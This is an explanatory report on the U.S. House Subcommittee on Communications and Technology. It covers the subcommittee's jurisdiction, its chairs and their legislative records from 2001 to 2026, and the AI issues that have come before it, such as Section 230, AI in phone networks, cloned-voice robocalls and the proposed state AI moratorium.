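# The House Subcommittee on Communications and Technology and artificial intelligence

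## What is the subcommittee, and what may it do?

The Subcommittee on Communications and Technology is one of six subcommittees of the U.S. House Committee on Energy and Commerce. It works on the laws governing telephones, broadcasting, the airwaves and the internet. Its members hold hearings, amend bills and question the officials who run the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). In January 2025 the full committee gave it 17 seats for Republicans, who held the House majority, and 14 for Democrats. Richard Hudson, a North Carolina Republican, chairs it, and Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, is the ranking member, the senior member of the minority party. The subcommittee has also taken up artificial intelligence (AI), which is not on the written list of its subjects.

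### Where its authority comes from

House Rule X assigns subjects to each standing committee, and the Speaker, on the advice of a nonpartisan parliamentarian, sends each new bill to every committee whose subjects it touches. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce has fifteen subjects, which it reprints in its *Rules of the Committee on Energy and Commerce* (2025). They range from public health to national energy policy, and the fourteenth is "Regulation of interstate and foreign communications." Rule X gives that subject to the full committee, which decides how much of it any subcommittee handles.

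The full Energy and Commerce Committee sets the number, size and subjects of its subcommittees every two years, at the start of each Congress. The majority party's members on the committee first agree on these among themselves, and the committee's chair then offers the result as a resolution. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the committee, offered the current one. Democrats will probably write the next. *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (Keith, 2026) reported on November 23 that they were preparing to take control of the committee. They could keep the subcommittee's subjects as they are, reword them or move some elsewhere.

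Hudson needs approval from the full committee's chair to set a hearing date. That chair also decides where to send a bill that falls within more than one subcommittee's jurisdiction (the subjects and agencies on which a panel may act). The chair may send the bill to two subcommittees at once, or to one after the other with a time limit. With the full committee's approval, the chair may also assemble a temporary subcommittee for it. The chair is especially likely to face this choice with AI bills, because one bill can cover communications, consumer protection, health and energy.

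### From a hearing to the House floor

A bill usually starts with a subcommittee hearing. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Chairmen Guthrie and Hudson Announce Hearing on Protecting Communications Networks* (July 15, 2026) gave the required week's notice of a hearing on six bills. One was the AI for Secure Networks Act, sponsored by Representatives Menendez, a Democrat, and Pfluger, a Republican. Others dealt with foreign robocalls and broadband planning. At a hearing, witnesses summarize testimony they have already filed in writing, and members of the two parties take turns questioning them for five minutes each but do not vote. A bill can also advance without a hearing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025).

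The next step is the subcommittee markup, a meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on whether to send it to the full committee. The subcommittee can only recommend its version, but that version can still shape the bill. The Congressional Research Service's *The Committee Markup Process in the House of Representatives* (2025) explains that the full committee most often uses it as the starting point for its own markup. Each provision then stays in the bill unless a majority votes to change it.

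Only a full committee can report a bill to the House. It votes on whether to do so at the end of its markup, and a majority of its members must be present. On September 2, 2026, for example, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce sent ten bills to the House floor after a single markup. The full committee can also bypass the subcommittee by acting on a bill within two weeks of receiving it or by voting to keep the bill at the full committee.

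After that, the majority party's leaders decide what the House will take up, and they never schedule many of the bills that committees report. Most bills that do reach the floor come up under a fast procedure with 40 minutes of debate, no floor amendments and a two-thirds vote for passage. For the rest, the House Rules Committee proposes terms of debate for each bill, and a simple majority can pass it. The Senate must then agree to the same text, and the president must sign it, unless two-thirds of each chamber override a veto. The House floor has been an obstacle for AI bills. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on September 17 that none of the eleven had reached it.

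### What it cannot do alone

The subcommittee cannot make law, put a bill before the House, or set an agency's budget. Congress separates authorizing a program from funding it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) describes. Legislative committees such as Energy and Commerce write the laws that create programs and define agencies' powers, and the Appropriations Committees write the bills that fund them. Subcommittee members who dislike what the FCC is doing can propose changes to its powers, but to cut its funding they have to persuade colleagues on the Appropriations Committee.

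The subcommittee cannot order the FCC to act. Starting in 1932, Congress passed laws that let a committee or a single chamber block an agency's planned action. The Supreme Court ruled this "legislative veto" unconstitutional in 1983, in *INS v. Chadha*. When Congress uses legislative power to change the rights or duties of people outside Congress, both chambers must pass a measure and present it to the president. A letter from the subcommittee's chair telling an agency to drop a rule is therefore a request.

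Requests from Congress can still be hard to refuse. The Congressional Research Service counts hundreds of legislative vetoes enacted since 1983, usually for the Appropriations Committees. It cites the scholar Louis Fisher's view that politics keeps them effective regardless of how a court would rule. But that leverage comes largely from control of money, which this subcommittee lacks.

The subcommittee has oversight power, which means it can review, monitor and supervise agencies and how they carry out the law. A 1946 statute requires committees to keep "continuous watchfulness" over the agencies that administer laws in their jurisdiction. Members call agency heads to testify, send them written questions, read the reports that agencies must submit by law, and draw on audits by the Government Accountability Office (Congress's auditor) and by agencies' own inspectors general. The political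 scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished "police patrol" oversight, in which members examine an agency regularly whether or not anyone has complained, from "fire alarm" oversight, in which members rely on citizens, companies and the press to report problems, which they then investigate.

The subcommittee can hold a hearing on a subject even if there is no bill on it. The Supreme Court held in 1927 that an inquiry is proper if Congress could legislate on its subject, and in 1957 that the power to investigate extends to "proposed or possibly needed laws". These rulings leave ample room for hearings on artificial intelligence, which Congress has barely regulated. The subcommittee cannot compel anyone to appear on its own, because the House Committee on Energy and Commerce lets only the full committee's chair issue subpoenas. Still, according to the Congressional Research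 Service's manual, officials behave differently when they expect committees to call them regularly.

### Its subjects, item by item

The resolution that the House Committee on Energy and Commerce took up in January 2025 gives the subcommittee jurisdiction over interstate and foreign communications by wire or wireless, among other subjects. The listed modes include telecommunications, mobile service, broadcast, cable, satellite and streaming. The subcommittee therefore covers phone calls, television, radio and internet access, and the phrase "or other mode" extends its jurisdiction to whatever replaces them. This breadth is consistent with the committee's complaint, in its oversight plan for 2025 and 2026, that separate and sometimes decades-old rules govern each kind of network, while companies increasingly use all of them to sell similar services.

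The next term is "technology generally," which has no definition. Much of the subcommittee's claim to jurisdiction over AI depends on it.

Spectrum means the radio frequencies that wireless services use. Strong signals on the same frequency in the same place interfere with one another, so someone has to decide who may transmit where. The FCC decides for non-federal users, such as companies and local governments, and NTIA decides for federal agencies, including the military. One agency may want to let mobile carriers use a band that the other's users already occupy, and the subcommittee oversees both agencies.

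Public safety communications covers 911 and the networks that police, firefighters and ambulance crews use. Members follow the move to Next Generation 911, which can carry data as well as voice. They also follow the work of the First Responder Network Authority (FirstNet), which is responsible for a national wireless network for emergency workers.

The subcommittee's jurisdiction also includes cybersecurity, as do the jurisdictions of four of the other five subcommittees. Here the term's natural meaning is the security of communications networks.

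The item "Internet and interactive computer service liability protection" refers to Section 230, which Congress added to communications law in 1996. It protects online services from most liability for what their users post. Someone defamed in a post can generally sue its writer but not the site that carried it. Section 230 also protects services that remove material in good faith, and it does not affect federal criminal law or intellectual property claims. The protection covers information that somebody else provided, so it may not apply to text that a company's own chatbot writes.

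Communications privacy and data security cover what phone and internet companies do with the records they hold, such as whom a customer called and from where. The Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Subcommittee handles consumer privacy more broadly.

The resolution also covers agencies. The FCC, an independent agency that Congress created in 1934, is run by commissioners and regulates telephone, broadcast, cable and satellite services as well as non-federal use of the airwaves. NTIA, which is part of the Commerce Department, manages federal spectrum and runs broadband grants. Its largest grant program is Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD), which Congress created in the 2021 infrastructure law with $42.45 billion. NTIA distributes the money through the states, which choose the companies that will build networks in places with poor service or none. The full committee promised in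 its oversight plan to examine whether BEAD money was reaching the right places and what protected it from waste and fraud.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, helps defend civilian federal networks and critical infrastructure, such as power and phone systems, against attack. The subcommittee has jurisdiction over the rest of that department only in matters connected with the subjects above.

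Finally, the subcommittee's jurisdiction covers "all aspects" of the Communications Act of 1934. The act created the FCC and still contains most of the law the agency applies, from broadcast licensing to limits on robocalls. It also includes Section 230.

### How the wording changed between 2019 and 2025

Much of this list is recent. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *116th Congress Subcommittee Jurisdictions and Ratios* contains the shorter 2019 version. The committee expanded the list in 2021 and kept the 2021 wording for this subcommittee in 2023.

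| Subject | 2019 | 2021 and 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening words | "Electronic communications" | "Electronic communications" | "Communications", with "electronic" as one kind |
| Broadband | Absent | Present | Present |
| Streaming and media | Absent | Absent | Present |
| "Technology generally" | Present | Present | Present |
| Spectrum management | Absent | Present | Present |
| Internet liability protection | Absent | Present | Present |
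| Privacy | "Privacy" | "Communications privacy" | "Communications privacy" |
| Homeland Security office | Office of Emergency Communications | CISA | CISA |
| Communications Act of 1934 | Absent | Absent | "All aspects" |
| Artificial intelligence | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The subcommittee could sometimes take up subjects that its written jurisdiction did not name. It held a hearing on spectrum policy in April 2017, four years before the word "spectrum" was added, because the older references to wireless communications, the FCC and NTIA already covered the subject. The 2021 additions seem largely to record work the subcommittee already did and to define its boundaries more sharply. Privacy is the exception, because the new wording narrowed the subcommittee's claim to that subject.

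The list has grown under both parties, so party control does not explain the changes well. Frank Pallone, the Democratic chair, proposed the longer version in 2021. His Republican successor, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, kept every word of it for this subcommittee, and Guthrie then added to it. This suggests that most of the list will survive the change of majority in January 2027, although Democrats will not have to keep it.

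### Where AI fits

The 2025 resolution does not name AI for any of the six subcommittees. The phrase that seems to fit AI best is "technology generally," in the Communications and Technology Subcommittee's jurisdiction. But a subcommittee cannot have more jurisdiction than its full committee, and technology is not among the full committee's fifteen subjects in Rule X. The phrase can therefore cover only technology questions that reach the full committee under another heading, such as communications or interstate commerce. Interstate commerce is also the first item in the jurisdiction of the Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Subcommittee.

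The subcommittee has a stronger claim to AI bills that involve the agencies and statutes named in its jurisdiction. A bill about AI that detects intrusions in phone networks is a communications and cybersecurity bill. A bill changing the robocall rules to deal with cloned voices would amend the Communications Act. A dispute over who is liable for a chatbot's words would come in under Section 230, and an AI condition on BEAD grants would come in because NTIA is on the list. A bill requiring AI developers to test their models before release has no similar link, so the subcommittee could claim it only as "technology generally". The full committee's chair would decide whether that was enough.

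The full committee's oversight plan followed a similar division. Its section on commerce, manufacturing and trade mentions AI in connection with privacy, advanced manufacturing and the Commerce Department's work, but its section on communications and technology does not mention AI. The subcommittee still held a hearing on AI that year, on June 4, 2025. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *AI in the Everyday* (2025) records the hearing, whose subtitle, "Current Applications and Future Frontiers in Communications and Technology", tied AI to the subcommittee's own field.

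## Who has led it, and what did they use it for?

Richard Hudson, who led the June 2025 hearing on AI, is the fifth person to chair the subcommittee since it took its present name in 2011. The five have spent far more time on the airwaves and broadband than on AI.

### Names and chairs since 2001

During the 1990s the full committee's telecommunications subcommittee also covered finance, and later trade and consumer protection. By March 2001 it was called the Subcommittee on Telecommunications and the Internet, according to the record of a hearing that month (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *FCC Chairman Michael K. Powell*, 2001). Fred Upton, a Michigan Republican, chaired it, and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, was its ranking member. At that hearing, Markey told Powell, whose father Colin was then secretary of state, that the FCC post gave him "a lot more power to affect the world."

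Markey became chair after Democrats won the House in 2006, and he kept the subcommittee's name. It appears on the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The Digital Future of the United States*, a series of hearings he opened in March 2007 with Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web. In 2009 the name became Communications, Technology, and the Internet, according to the committee Republicans' website. Rick Boucher, a Virginia Democrat, chaired the subcommittee for two years before losing his seat in the 2010 election, when Republicans took back the House.

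The new majority dropped "the Internet" from the subcommittee's name in January 2011. ASDWA, an association of state drinking-water officials, noted the change in *House Energy & Commerce Gets New Look* (2011).

| Years | Name | Chair |
|---|---|---|
| 2001–2006 | Telecommunications and the Internet | Fred Upton (R-Michigan) |
| 2007–2008 | Telecommunications and the Internet | Ed Markey (D-Massachusetts) |
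| 2009–2010 | Communications, Technology, and the Internet | Rick Boucher (D-Virginia) |
| 2011–2016 | Communications and Technology | Greg Walden (R-Oregon) |
| 2017–2018 | Communications and Technology | Marsha Blackburn (R-Tennessee) |
| 2019–2022 | Communications and Technology | Mike Doyle (D-Pennsylvania) |
| 2023–2024 | Communications and Technology | Bob Latta (R-Ohio) |
| 2025–2026 | Communications and Technology | Richard Hudson (R-North Carolina) |

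### Greg Walden, 2011–2016

Walden, a former radio station owner, held the chair longer than anyone since. Upton, by then chair of the full committee, gave him the post (The Hill, *Upton announces Republicans on Energy and Commerce subcommittees*), kept him in it two years later (NextTV, *Walden Remains Atop Communications Subcommittee*), and did so again for 2015 and 2016 (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *Upton Releases Republican Subcommittee Rosters for 114th Congress*). Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, was the ranking member throughout.

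Walden's main achievement was a spectrum law. Television stations held frequencies that mobile carriers wanted, and the FCC had no good way to get the stations to leave. The law addressed this with a two-part "incentive auction." First, the FCC offered stations steadily lower prices to give up their channels, and a station could drop out when the offer fell too low. Then carriers bid rising prices for the frequencies that the remaining sellers would free. The sale closed only if the carriers' bids covered the payments to stations and certain other costs. Otherwise, the FCC tried again with fewer channels.

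The subcommittee did much of the early drafting and approved a bill along these lines in December 2011. House and Senate negotiators, including Walden, then worked out a compromise and attached it to a payroll tax cut that became law in February 2012. The same law created FirstNet, a network for emergency workers. When the incentive auction closed in 2017, carriers had bid about $19.8 billion, of which roughly $10 billion went to broadcasters.

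Walden had less success with net neutrality, the principle that an internet provider should not block, slow or charge extra for particular websites and services. The FCC adopted net neutrality rules in December 2010. Walden tried to overturn them under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress repeal a recent regulation by simple majorities in both chambers, subject to the president's signature. The subcommittee approved his resolution in March 2011, and the House passed it in April by 240 to 179. The Senate rejected it that November.

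A federal appeals court threw out most of the rules in 2014 because the FCC had classified broadband as a lightly regulated "information service" and then regulated it like phone service. The FCC responded in 2015 by reclassifying broadband as a telecommunications service under Title II of the Communications Act, the part written for telephone monopolies. A few weeks earlier, Walden, Upton and Senator John Thune had offered a compromise draft that would have written bans on blocking and slowing traffic into the statute while barring the FCC from using Title II. Democrats would not give up Title II, and the draft did not advance.

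### Marsha Blackburn, 2017–2018

Blackburn took over, with Mike Doyle as ranking member, just as Republicans gained control of the White House and both chambers of Congress. She first targeted privacy rules that the FCC had adopted in October 2016, which required internet providers to get customers' permission before using or sharing sensitive information such as browsing history. Supporters pointed out that a provider can see nearly everywhere a customer goes online. Opponents objected that websites and advertising companies, which collect similar information, would face looser rules from the Federal Trade Commission.

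Blackburn introduced a House resolution to cancel the privacy rules, again under the Congressional Review Act. The Senate passed its own version first, and the House passed that version in March 2017 by 215 to 205. President Trump signed it in April. Blackburn was the measure's leading advocate in the House, but the subcommittee never held a markup on it. The repeal has had a lasting effect because the Act also bars an agency from issuing a rule that is "substantially the same" unless Congress authorizes it.

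The FCC reauthorization was closer to ordinary subcommittee work. Congress had not passed one since 1990, though it had funded the agency every year. The subcommittee and the full committee marked up Blackburn's bill, named RAY BAUM'S Act after a late staff director of the full committee, and the House passed it by voice vote in March 2018. Congressional leaders then included it in that month's large spending law. The act authorized the FCC's budget for two years, added money for television stations that had to change channels after the incentive auction, and extended the ban on fraudulent caller ID to text messages and calls from abroad.

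### Mike Doyle, 2019–2022

After Democrats won the House in 2018, Doyle became chair and Latta became the ranking member. The House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Pallone Announces Energy & Commerce Subcommittee Chairs and Democratic Roster* (2021) records that Doyle remained chair for a second term.

Net neutrality came first. The Republican-led FCC had repealed the 2015 rules in December 2017. Doyle's Save the Internet Act would have restored them by statute and barred the FCC from repealing them again. The subcommittee marked up the bill in March 2019, the full committee did so a week later, and the House passed it 232 to 190 on April 10. The Senate's Republican leaders never took it up, which makes the bill perhaps the clearest example of both a determined chair's influence and its limits.

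The largest sum for broadband during Doyle's term came from the 2021 infrastructure law, which a bipartisan group of senators negotiated. Democrats on the full committee had proposed $80 billion for building networks that year, but the House accepted the Senate's text in November by 228 to 206. The law contained about $65 billion for broadband, including BEAD and $14.2 billion for the Affordable Connectivity Program, which took up to $30 a month off most eligible households' internet bills. Doyle and his colleagues had argued for years for spending on this scale, but they did not write the final terms, and later chairs had to supervise programs that the Senate had largely designed.

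### Bob Latta, 2023–2024

The FCC lost its power to auction spectrum two months into Latta's term, when Doris Matsui was ranking member. Congress first gave the agency that power in 1993 and has always attached an expiry date, partly because budget rules let Congress count expected auction revenue against new spending. This makes each extension useful in negotiations. The House passed another short extension in February 2023, but senators could not agree on its terms, partly because of a dispute over a band the military uses for radar. The authority lapsed on March 9.

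T-Mobile had already paid about $304 million for licenses it won in a 2022 auction, but after the lapse the FCC concluded that it could no longer issue them. Congress passed a separate law in December 2023 to release them. In May 2023, the full committee had unanimously approved a longer renewal that set aside some of the expected revenue for network security and 911. The House never voted on that bill, and the lapse outlasted Latta's chairmanship. The committee's agreement could not settle the dispute, which also involved the Pentagon, the Senate and the Armed Services committees.

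Latta's other main subject was BEAD. The subcommittee questioned Alan Davidson, then head of NTIA, about the program's pace and conditions. Republicans objected to its preference for fiber-optic cable and to its requirements on labor, climate and low-cost service plans. Democrats replied that the 2021 law itself required new coverage maps and several rounds of state planning before construction could start. Both arguments had some merit. By the end of 2024, three years after Congress created the program, it had not connected any homes, and the hearings had not changed its rules.

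### Richard Hudson, 2025–2026

Congress restored the auction authority in Hudson's first year, though the subcommittee was again not mainly responsible. It held a hearing on wireless policy in January 2025, but the renewal was part of that summer's Republican tax and budget law. The full committee approved its part of the package in May without a subcommittee markup, and senators then revised the spectrum terms. The final law, which Trump signed on July 4, restored the authority through September 2034 and directed the government to find 800 megahertz of spectrum for auction, with protections for some military bands.

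Oversight of the FCC belonged more fully to the subcommittee. In January 2026 it questioned the agency's three commissioners, including Chairman Brendan Carr. Republicans largely backed Carr's effort to remove old regulations, while Democrats were more concerned with his public pressure on broadcasters, most famously his September 2025 warning to ABC and its affiliates over the comedian Jimmy Kimmel.

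Hudson also opened a review of the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which had rewritten much of the 1934 act to bring competition to telephone and cable markets. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *C&T Subcommittee Holds Hearing to Review the 1996 Telecom Act* quotes his view that "it's time we update our laws". One witness, Chip Pickering, a former Republican congressman, recommended keeping the light regulation that he credited to the 1996 act and extending it to the energy supply and fiber that data centers need. Another witness, the policy analyst Adam Thierer, was more critical of the act. He argued that Congress had given the FCC broad power to stop applying outdated requirements and had simply hoped that the agency would use it. He wanted lawmakers to clear out such rules themselves, a job that Hudson did not get to finish.

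### What lasted and what reversed

The subcommittee has kept working on robocalls through every change of majority. The extension of the caller ID law in Blackburn's 2018 act led to the TRACED Act of 2019, which required phone companies to adopt technology that checks whether a call really comes from the number it displays. The final version is named after Frank Pallone, the Democratic chair of the full committee, and Thune, a Republican senator, and the House passed it 417 to 3. The subcommittee took up foreign robocalls again in July 2026.

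Network security has followed a similar course. In 2020 Congress barred carriers from spending federal subsidies on equipment the government considers a security threat, chiefly from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, and promised to help small carriers replace what they already had. The bill's House sponsors included Democrats Pallone and Matsui and Republicans Walden and Brett Guthrie. The first appropriation of $1.9 billion fell about $3 billion short of the carriers' costs. Congress covered the gap in the defense law of December 2024, after Latta's committee tried to do so through the spectrum bill.

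Both parties want more spectrum for commercial use and better rural broadband, and both have members who represent places with poor service. They disagree about how much spectrum the military should give up and what companies should have to promise in return for broadband grants. In June 2025, under the Trump administration, NTIA dropped the BEAD broadband grant program's preference for fiber and many of its labor and climate requirements, but the program continued.

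Net neutrality policy, by contrast, has changed with the party in the White House. A Democratic-led FCC brought back the Title II rules in April 2024, and a federal appeals court struck them down in January 2025. The court relied on a 2024 Supreme Court decision that judges need not defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. That probably ends the FCC's cycle of adopting and repealing the rules, since a future commission would face the same obstacle. Supporters of the rules now need Congress to pass a bill like Doyle's, and through January 2029 they would also need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

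The subcommittee's attitude to the FCC has reversed just as regularly. Members of each party have tended to find the agency overbearing when the other party's president appoints its chair. Walden pushed to limit the agency's procedures when Democrats ran it, and Doyle attacked its decisions when Republicans were in charge. From 2027 a Democratic majority will again face a Republican-led FCC, as Doyle's did in 2019 and 2020.

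### The November 2026 election

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, 2026. Hudson, who was also running the Republican Party's national campaign for the House, lost North Carolina's ninth district to Richard Ojeda, a retired Army major. Hearn (2026), in *GOP Loses House Communications Panel Chairman Richard Hudson in Shocking Defeat*, reported that Hudson conceded the next day while trailing by about 6,000 votes. The Associated Press had reportedly not called the race by then, but by November 10 it was reporting the defeat as settled, in a story carried by ABC News, *Here are some of the House seats that Democrats didn't expect* (2026). Hudson remains chair of the subcommittee until the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027.

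Matsui ran against a fellow Democrat, Sacramento city council member Mai Vang. Vang, 41, argued for generational change; Matsui is 82 and has served in the House since 2005. Matsui won, according to the Associated Press's *Democrat Doris Matsui wins reelection to U.S. House* (2026).

That leaves her as the likely next chair. Keith (2026) wrote in *Matsui Puts Broadband Affordability, FCC Accountability at Center of Next Congress* on November 18 that she "could take the gavel" and would prioritize affordable broadband and holding the Trump administration to account. Affordability has been more pressing since the Affordable Connectivity Program ran out of money in 2024, but reviving a subsidy like it would take new funding and a new law.

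Accountability is easier to start on, because the House can hold hearings without the Senate or the president. Keith (2026), in *Democratic Congress Could Put New Pressure on FCC Chairman Brendan Carr*, expected more investigations and hearings on the FCC's decisions. Hendrix and Jackson (2026) also give the FCC its own category in the running list of planned inquiries in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. But two days after the election, Broadband Breakfast reported that lawyers at the firm Wiley Rein expected plenty of oversight but no significant change in the FCC's agenda.

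Democrats do not appear to have formally chosen a chair for the subcommittee as of early December. In 2021 the full committee's Democratic members elected the subcommittee chairs, and Pallone announced them on January 15, nearly two weeks into the new Congress. House Democrats were still filling party posts at the start of this month. Congresswoman Debbie Wasserman Schultz's *Speaker-Designate Jeffries Announces Wasserman Schultz as Co-Chair of Steering & Policy Committee* (2026), dated December 2, concerns the party panel that recommends committee assignments. As ranking member, Matsui has a strong claim to the chair, but her colleagues still have to vote.

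## How did AI questions come before it?

The subcommittee first considered artificial intelligence mainly in relation to social media, and whether companies should be held responsible for what their software recommends. Members later took up AI in phone and internet networks. In 2025 they began to argue over whether states may regulate AI at all.

### Recommendation algorithms and Section 230

YouTube, Facebook and TikTok use machine learning to rank posts, predicting from people's past behavior what will keep them watching. Between 2019 and 2021, under chairman Mike Doyle, members repeatedly asked whether Section 230, which shields companies from liability for what users post, should also protect a company's decision to recommend a post.

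The subcommittee held three of these hearings jointly with the full committee's consumer protection subcommittee. In October 2019, executives from Reddit and Google defended the legal shield that lets sites moderate content without facing a lawsuit over every decision. In June 2020, Hany Farid, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, put much of the blame for online disinformation on ranking systems. He argued that outrage holds attention, so software built to hold attention spreads outrage. The heads of Facebook, Google and Twitter testified in March 2021, eleven weeks after the attack on the Capitol. Doyle asked each whether his platform bore some responsibility for the attack, and only Twitter's Jack Dorsey said yes, with qualifications.

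Both parties wanted to change Section 230, but in opposite directions. Democrats generally thought platforms left up too much harmful material, while Republicans thought platforms took down too much conservative opinion.

The Democrats' main proposal on algorithms was the Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act, which the subcommittee considered at a hearing in December 2021. A platform would have lost its Section 230 protection if it knowingly or recklessly made a personalized recommendation that contributed materially to physical or severe emotional injury. The bill exempted small services and results that a user had searched for. Critics replied that no company can tell which of its billions of recommendations will hurt someone, so a cautious one would stop recommending anything on a sensitive subject, including support groups. The subcommittee never voted on the bill. In August 2024,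 a federal appeals court achieved part of what the bill sought when it held that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own speech, which Section 230 does not cover.

In May 2024 the full committee's chair, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, and ranking member, Frank Pallone, published a draft bill that would have ended Section 230 after December 31, 2025. They wanted the deadline to force technology companies to negotiate a replacement. Advocates for startups objected that small sites could not afford to defend even the lawsuits they would win. The subcommittee held a hearing on the draft that month, but the full committee never sent it to the House floor.

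Ending the shield would also have made moot the newer question of whether it covers text that an AI system writes itself. The shield covers only other people's information, and the law counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information as its provider. A chatbot's developer seems to fit that description. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested as much during a Supreme Court argument in 2023, and the law's two original sponsors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have said they did not mean to protect such output. The opposing argument is that a chatbot recombines other people's writing in response to a user's request, much as a search engine assembles excerpts. That is plausible when the chatbot quotes a web page, but much less so when it invents an accusation. In an early case, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 in a radio host's suit over a false ChatGPT answer, but it relied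 on ordinary defamation law and did not settle whether the shield applies.

### AI inside the networks

On November 14, 2023, under its chair, Bob Latta, the subcommittee held a hearing called "Leveraging AI to Enhance American Communications." One exchange concerned the FCC's map of broadband service, which helps determine where grant money goes. The map relies on coverage reports from internet providers, which often contain errors, and the FCC corrects it as consumers and others challenge the reports. Broadband Breakfast's *House Subcommittee Witnesses Disagree on AI for Broadband Maps* (2023) reported that Courtney Lang of ITI, a technology trade group, suggested using machine learning on past data to identify buildings that the map probably labels correctly as having adequate service. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution warned that there might not be enough data, since rural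 records are often sparse and poor. Her objection is serious because the grant program exists largely for the places where a model would have the least data.

The hearing came two weeks after President Biden's executive order on AI, which required developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests to the government. The order also encouraged the FCC to examine AI's role in managing spectrum and in robocalls. Akin's *House Energy and Commerce Committee’s Communications and Technology Subcommittee Holds Hearing* (2023), a law firm's summary, reports that Doris Matsui praised the order and McMorris Rodgers criticized it for not taking a "market-driven approach." Latta, McMorris Rodgers and Pallone all called for a national privacy standard. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office.

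The subcommittee, chaired by Richard Hudson, held another hearing on networks on June 4, 2025. The Republican staff's memo for members, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Communications and Technology Subcommittee Hearing* (2025), listed three questions: how AI could make networks more efficient, how it could protect them from attack, and what opportunities and challenges it brought to the industry. The memo discussed Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that got into American phone networks and went undetected for more than a year. AI might notice the small irregularities such intruders leave, but the memo acknowledged that attackers also use AI.

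Jim Shea, chief executive of a 48-person company called DeepSig, gave the most concrete account of what AI does in a network. A phone's signal reaches a cell tower in several versions, some slightly late because they bounced off buildings, mixed with other transmissions and random electrical noise. The receiver has to reconstruct what the phone sent. Usually the phone includes short preset patterns in its signal. The tower compares the pattern it received with the original, estimates how the signal was distorted on the way, and reverses that distortion in the rest of the message. Shea told members that conventional software uses the same simplified method for this everywhere. DeepSig's software learns from the signals that arrive at a particular site, including its usual echoes and interference. The receiver can then recover more of each message, so fewer calls drop and a carrier can send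 more data over the same frequencies.

DeepSig also makes software that recognizes who is transmitting, which is relevant to the subcommittee's long dispute over military spectrum. Carriers already share one band with Navy radars on ships. Aircraft and ground vehicles move much faster than ships, and Shea said earlier sharing systems could take minutes to change frequencies. He thought AI could detect a military user within milliseconds and move commercial traffic out of the way. If he is right, the Pentagon could keep using some bands while carriers use them too. But Shea was describing his own product, and no military witness was there to say whether it would be fast or reliable enough.

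Ronnie Vasishta, who runs the chipmaker NVIDIA's telecom business, discussed 6G, the next generation of wireless technology, which the industry aims to finish by 2030. He noted that no American company makes the main wireless network equipment. He saw an opening in networks that run radio processing and AI on the same computers, because carriers could then add features through software updates instead of replacing hardware. He asked Congress to support research and help American companies shape international standards.

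Chip Pickering, who leads the trade association INCOMPAS, saw construction as the pressing need. One INCOMPAS member expected fiber capacity to data centers to grow sixfold in five years. Pickering complained that railroads could delay a fiber crossing by up to 18 months and charge as much as $40,000 for it.

Asad Ramzanali, a technology policy researcher at Vanderbilt University, divided AI into four layers, applications, models, cloud computing and chips, and argued that each raises its own policy questions. He called AI a "normal technology," meaning that it is powerful but existing policy tools can handle it. He also told members, whose work includes 911, that an operator may need time just to identify a caller's language, and that according to one official, AI translation could save up to six minutes.

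### Cloned voices and the bills of July 2026

Members of both parties brought up robocalls at the 2025 hearing. Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, said Americans had received more than 52 billion of them in 2024. Ramzanali explained that scammers use AI to write scripts for particular audiences, to imitate someone the victim knows, and to read the script aloud. Gus Bilirakis, a Florida Republican, said AI helps label likely spam calls but that prosecutions remained rare.

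The FCC had dealt with part of the problem in February 2024, a month after thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the primary. The commissioners ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices are artificial under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice." Callers therefore generally need the recipient's consent before using an AI-generated voice. The ruling gave state attorneys general a firmer basis for lawsuits, but it did not make anonymous callers abroad easier to find.

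It also left the FCC free to make exceptions. ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026) reported on October 7 that the agency was taking comments on a request from the Club for Growth, a conservative group, to let political organizations use artificial or recorded voices in calls to cellphones without consent. The group argued that political speech should be treated at least as favorably as delivery notices. Anna Gomez, the commission's only Democrat, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation."

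On July 22, 2026, the subcommittee heard two bills that explicitly address AI. The QUIET Act, from Representatives Sorensen and Ciscomani, would require anyone who uses AI to imitate a human in a robocall or automated text to disclose it at the start. It would also double the maximum penalties when a caller uses AI to impersonate someone in order to defraud or harm people. The disclosure rule would help with campaigns and businesses that intend to obey the law, but scammers will not disclose their use of AI, so the higher penalties would matter only if investigators catch them.

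Judging by its title, the AI for Secure Networks Act addresses the defensive use of AI that the 2025 staff memo described. Both of its sponsors, Menendez and Pfluger, sit on the subcommittee. In the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's announcement, Guthrie and Hudson called all six bills at the July hearing bipartisan. By Saxena's September count, however, bipartisan support had not been enough to get AI bills to the House floor, so at best these two bills were still waiting to reach it.

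### The ten-year moratorium

The sharpest arguments at the June 2025 hearing were about a proposed ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state and local AI laws, which the staff memo did not mention. The House had passed the moratorium on May 22, by 215 to 214, as part of a tax and budget bill. The full committee had written the provision and attached it to $500 million for AI in the federal government. Like the bill's spectrum terms, the moratorium bypassed the subcommittee, whose members debated it in public two weeks after the House vote.

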